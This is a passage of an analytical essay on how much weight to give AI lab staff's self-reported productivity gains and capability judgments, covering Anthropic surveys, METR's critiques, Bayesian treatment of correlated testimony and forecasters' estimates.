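| November 2025 | Heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 | Median 2 times, mean over 3 |
| March 2026 | 130 research staff, about Claude Mythos Preview | Median about 4 times |
| Mid-2026 | Staff in informal polls, about Claude Mythos 5 | About 6 times |
| October 2026 | Staff in informal polls, about the newest internal model | About 12 times |

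The November figures come from the researcher Hjalmar Wijk's summary of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.5, as quoted by wunan.

The question in the March poll was more careful than the one in the 2025 survey. Staff estimated their output with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI models at all, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude extra work such as the optional dashboards. Anthropic still expected the true gain to be "somewhat lower" than fourfold, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and partly because of METR's findings. But it considered it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster.

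News reports disagree about the October speedup figure, which came from polls on the company's Slack. The Indian Express reports an average of about 12 times, double the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae (2026) writes that staff estimated they could work up to 12 times as fast, which would make 12 the maximum rather than the average. According to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a gain for one person isn't an equal gain for the company.

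METR's second reason can explain much of the difference between a twelvefold gain and METR's own estimate that the company's progress had roughly doubled. Suppose AI makes a researcher 12 times as fast at work that used to fill half of her 40-hour week, and no faster at the rest. The first half now takes 1 hour and 40 minutes and the other half still takes 20 hours, so she is only about 1.8 times as fast overall. She could still honestly answer "12 times" in the poll if she was thinking about the work she gives to Claude.

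As respondents use AI more, they also find it harder to estimate how much they would produce without it. In August 2025, most people could remember recent work without Claude. By October 2026, an engineer making that estimate might have had to think back a year or more, to different projects and perhaps to skills that had since faded.

In a larger survey of AI use in early 2026, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and about value, which it defined by what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". The median estimates were a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value. An engineer who makes three charts in the time one used to take has tripled her speed, but if the team needed only one chart, she has hardly increased the value of her work. Pollsters who ask about "productivity" without specifying speed or value will get a mixture of both. METR's staff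 gave the lowest estimates in the survey. They may have judged more accurately because they knew about the 2025 trial, or they may have lowered their answers to fit it.

### When low answers suit the company

Anthropic has also used a staff survey to argue that a model was not yet dangerously capable. Its February 2026 Risk Report relied mainly on answers from 16 employees to claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that this evidence could not support the conclusion.

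The key question was whether the model could take over an entry-level researcher's job within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people would all have ticked that box whether they thought the chance was 1% or 45%. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

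Five of the 16 first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them by direct message and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It also reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

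Asking people what they meant is good practice. But METR points out that Anthropic asked only those whose answers implied higher risk, and that they might feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. The summaries METR saw gave no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard. It would have been fairer to question all 16 respondents, or a random selection, since some who ticked "Unlikely" may also have misunderstood the question.

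Staff could see from the survey's title and opening that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level. The main question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this framing might lead staff to understate what the model could do. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but based that judgment on outside evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without a credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

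Staff at one company may therefore have reasons to overestimate productivity, which makes the product and its skilled users look good, and to underestimate a model's ability to replace a researcher, which avoids the need for stricter safeguards and reassures researchers about their own jobs. These motives could bias even honest answers. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) describes a later survey in which one of 18 Anthropic researchers thought Claude Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level colleague. This is consistent with a fourfold gain in output, because a tool can help a great deal without being able to do the job alone.

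### How much one report should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate the weight of a report. The odds that a claim is true, after somebody asserts it, are the earlier odds multiplied by

chance of the report if the claim is true / chance of the report if it is false

Suppose a company's engineers have a 90% chance of saying that a new model doubled their output if it did. If it didn't, they still have a 60% chance of saying so, because they are excited about the model or can't measure their output. One such report multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so a reader who thought the claim 50% likely should now think it 60% likely.

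If ten engineers independently made the same report, the odds would be multiplied by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and the probability would reach 98%. But ten colleagues use the same model, read the same internal announcements and may own shares in the same company. If a shared mood would lead all ten to make the report even when the claim is false, the tenth report adds no evidence beyond the first.

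Real reports fall somewhere between fully independent and perfectly correlated. By a formula from survey statistics, ten correlated reports are worth roughly 10 / (1 + 9ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between any two of them.

| Correlation between reports | Equivalent independent reports | Probability of the claim, starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 98% |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 81% |
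| 0.5 | 1.8 | 68% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% |

Polling 130 people reduces the random error in the median answer, but not a bias they all share.

In the same example, an engineer who says the model has not doubled her output provides stronger evidence. She would say this 10% of the time if the claim were true and 40% of the time if it were false, so her report divides the odds that the claim is true by four. It takes more than three independent endorsements to offset her report.

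Selective quotation can make a practitioner's report nearly worthless as evidence. If only 2% of staff would make a striking claim when it's false, there is still a 93% chance that at least one person in a group of 130 makes it. A company that looks for such a quotation will usually find one, whether or not the claim is true.

### Sceptics and people who changed their minds

Wijk suspected that the self-reports for Claude Opus 4.5 were inflated. He also complained that Anthropic had given very little evidence to rule out a dramatic acceleration of AI research, so his scepticism about the numbers didn't make him less worried.

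The writer of Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* would expect transformative AI much sooner if the claim in the title were true. The essay asks Anthropic to give its institutional view with precise definitions, for instance by having its co-founder Jared Kaplan estimate how much AI speeds up the company's labour. It also suggests that an outside party question employees and managers, and it asks Anthropic to say so if it thinks the survey mostly reflects a mood.

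Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and co-wrote *AI 2027*, put the speed-up in coding at twofold in spring 2026 for his forecasting model, according to the project. He took 1.04, from METR's second trial, as something like a lower bound. He also considered the survey's fourfold figure and a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who put the speed-up for research labour as a whole at 1.7. He gave the survey some weight without taking it at face value. But the inputs measure different things, and agreement among forecasters who share their estimates is not independent confirmation.

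Low estimates can be wrong too. Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 was well below METR's later estimate, and thezvi writes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. A finding that contradicts investigators' expectations deserves more weight than one that confirms them, because investigators are less likely to read an unexpected result into ambiguous data.

Ajeya Cotra of METR changed her mind within a month of publishing her forecasts for 2026. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she writes that she had put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of the year at 10%. Other forecasters thought this a bit high, but 10% seemed right to her again after Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. She still thought full automation was much more likely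 to come in the next three to five years than in 2026.

Cotra names the METR test result that changed her mind, so readers can judge whether it should change theirs. Her change of mind is not further evidence for anyone who has already taken that result into account. Testimony from someone who has changed their mind adds evidence only if it rests on experience that the reader doesn't have.

In July 2026, Noam Brown of OpenAI told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. He can observe his own preference, and the comparison is fairly clear. But he was answering a question about whether OpenAI was on track to meet its public goal of building an automated research intern, so he had a reason to say yes. "Most tasks" may also leave out the hardest ones, and companies take on interns partly to train future researchers. His preference is compatible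 with OpenAI's later finding that agents completed only about a third of 4–8 hour tasks, since a researcher may prefer an assistant that often fails if trying it takes only a few minutes.

In August, Brown admitted that OpenAI had failed on other mathematical problems. This admission deserves more trust than his praise of GPT-5.6, because it made the company's announced advances look less impressive.

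### When testimony is useful

Surveys could include many more questions about specific events. A company could ask staff when they last wrote a function by hand, or how many of the last five tasks they gave to an agent needed correction, instead of how many times more productive they are. People can answer these questions from memory, and the company can check a sample of the answers against session records. If staff reported one correction in five tasks and the records showed three, the company would learn how far to trust the rest of the survey.

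Asking the same question repeatedly is useful even when the answers are biased. If everyone always overstates their gain by a factor of three, a reported rise from 6 to 12 is really a rise from 2 to 4, which is still a doubling. The bias cancels only if it stays constant, which requires similar respondents, the same wording and a comparison they can still imagine. Anthropic's figures grew eightfold from August 2025 to October 2026, but the questions and respondents changed, so the figures can't be treated as a trend. METR's survey used the same wording for 2025, 2026 and 2027, but respondents had to recall 2025 and predict 2027. Asking the question again in 2027 would provide better evidence.

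Statements against interest deserve extra weight, but a speaker's interest isn't always obvious. Sam McCandlish's remark that it is hard to say how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research came shortly before the company's planned sale of shares, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A bigger claim might have pleased investors, but it might also have embarrassed a company whose chief executive had just called for slower progress, so caution was not clearly against McCandlish's interest. The 2025 finding that more than half of the staff could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work is a clearer statement against interest, because Anthropic sells a product meant for delegation.

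An employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* described good days, when everything seems automated, and bad days, when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". The description of bad days is less flattering to Claude and to the speaker. It also suggests that people can lose track of work they no longer do themselves, a problem that output counts would not show.

Practitioners often notice problems before anyone has a test for them. In Anthropic's 2025 interviews, an engineer described a "cold start problem" in which Claude lacked much of what she knew about her team's code, and explaining it would have taken longer than doing the work. A security engineer recalled a clever solution from Claude whose danger only an experienced person would recognise. Neither remark shows how common the problem is, but a researcher could design an experiment to test either.

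METR's second trial itself depended on testimony of this kind. METR could not have learned from the recorded times that developers were holding back the tasks on which AI helped most. It found out by asking the developers, who admitted doing this even though it made them look like worse participants.
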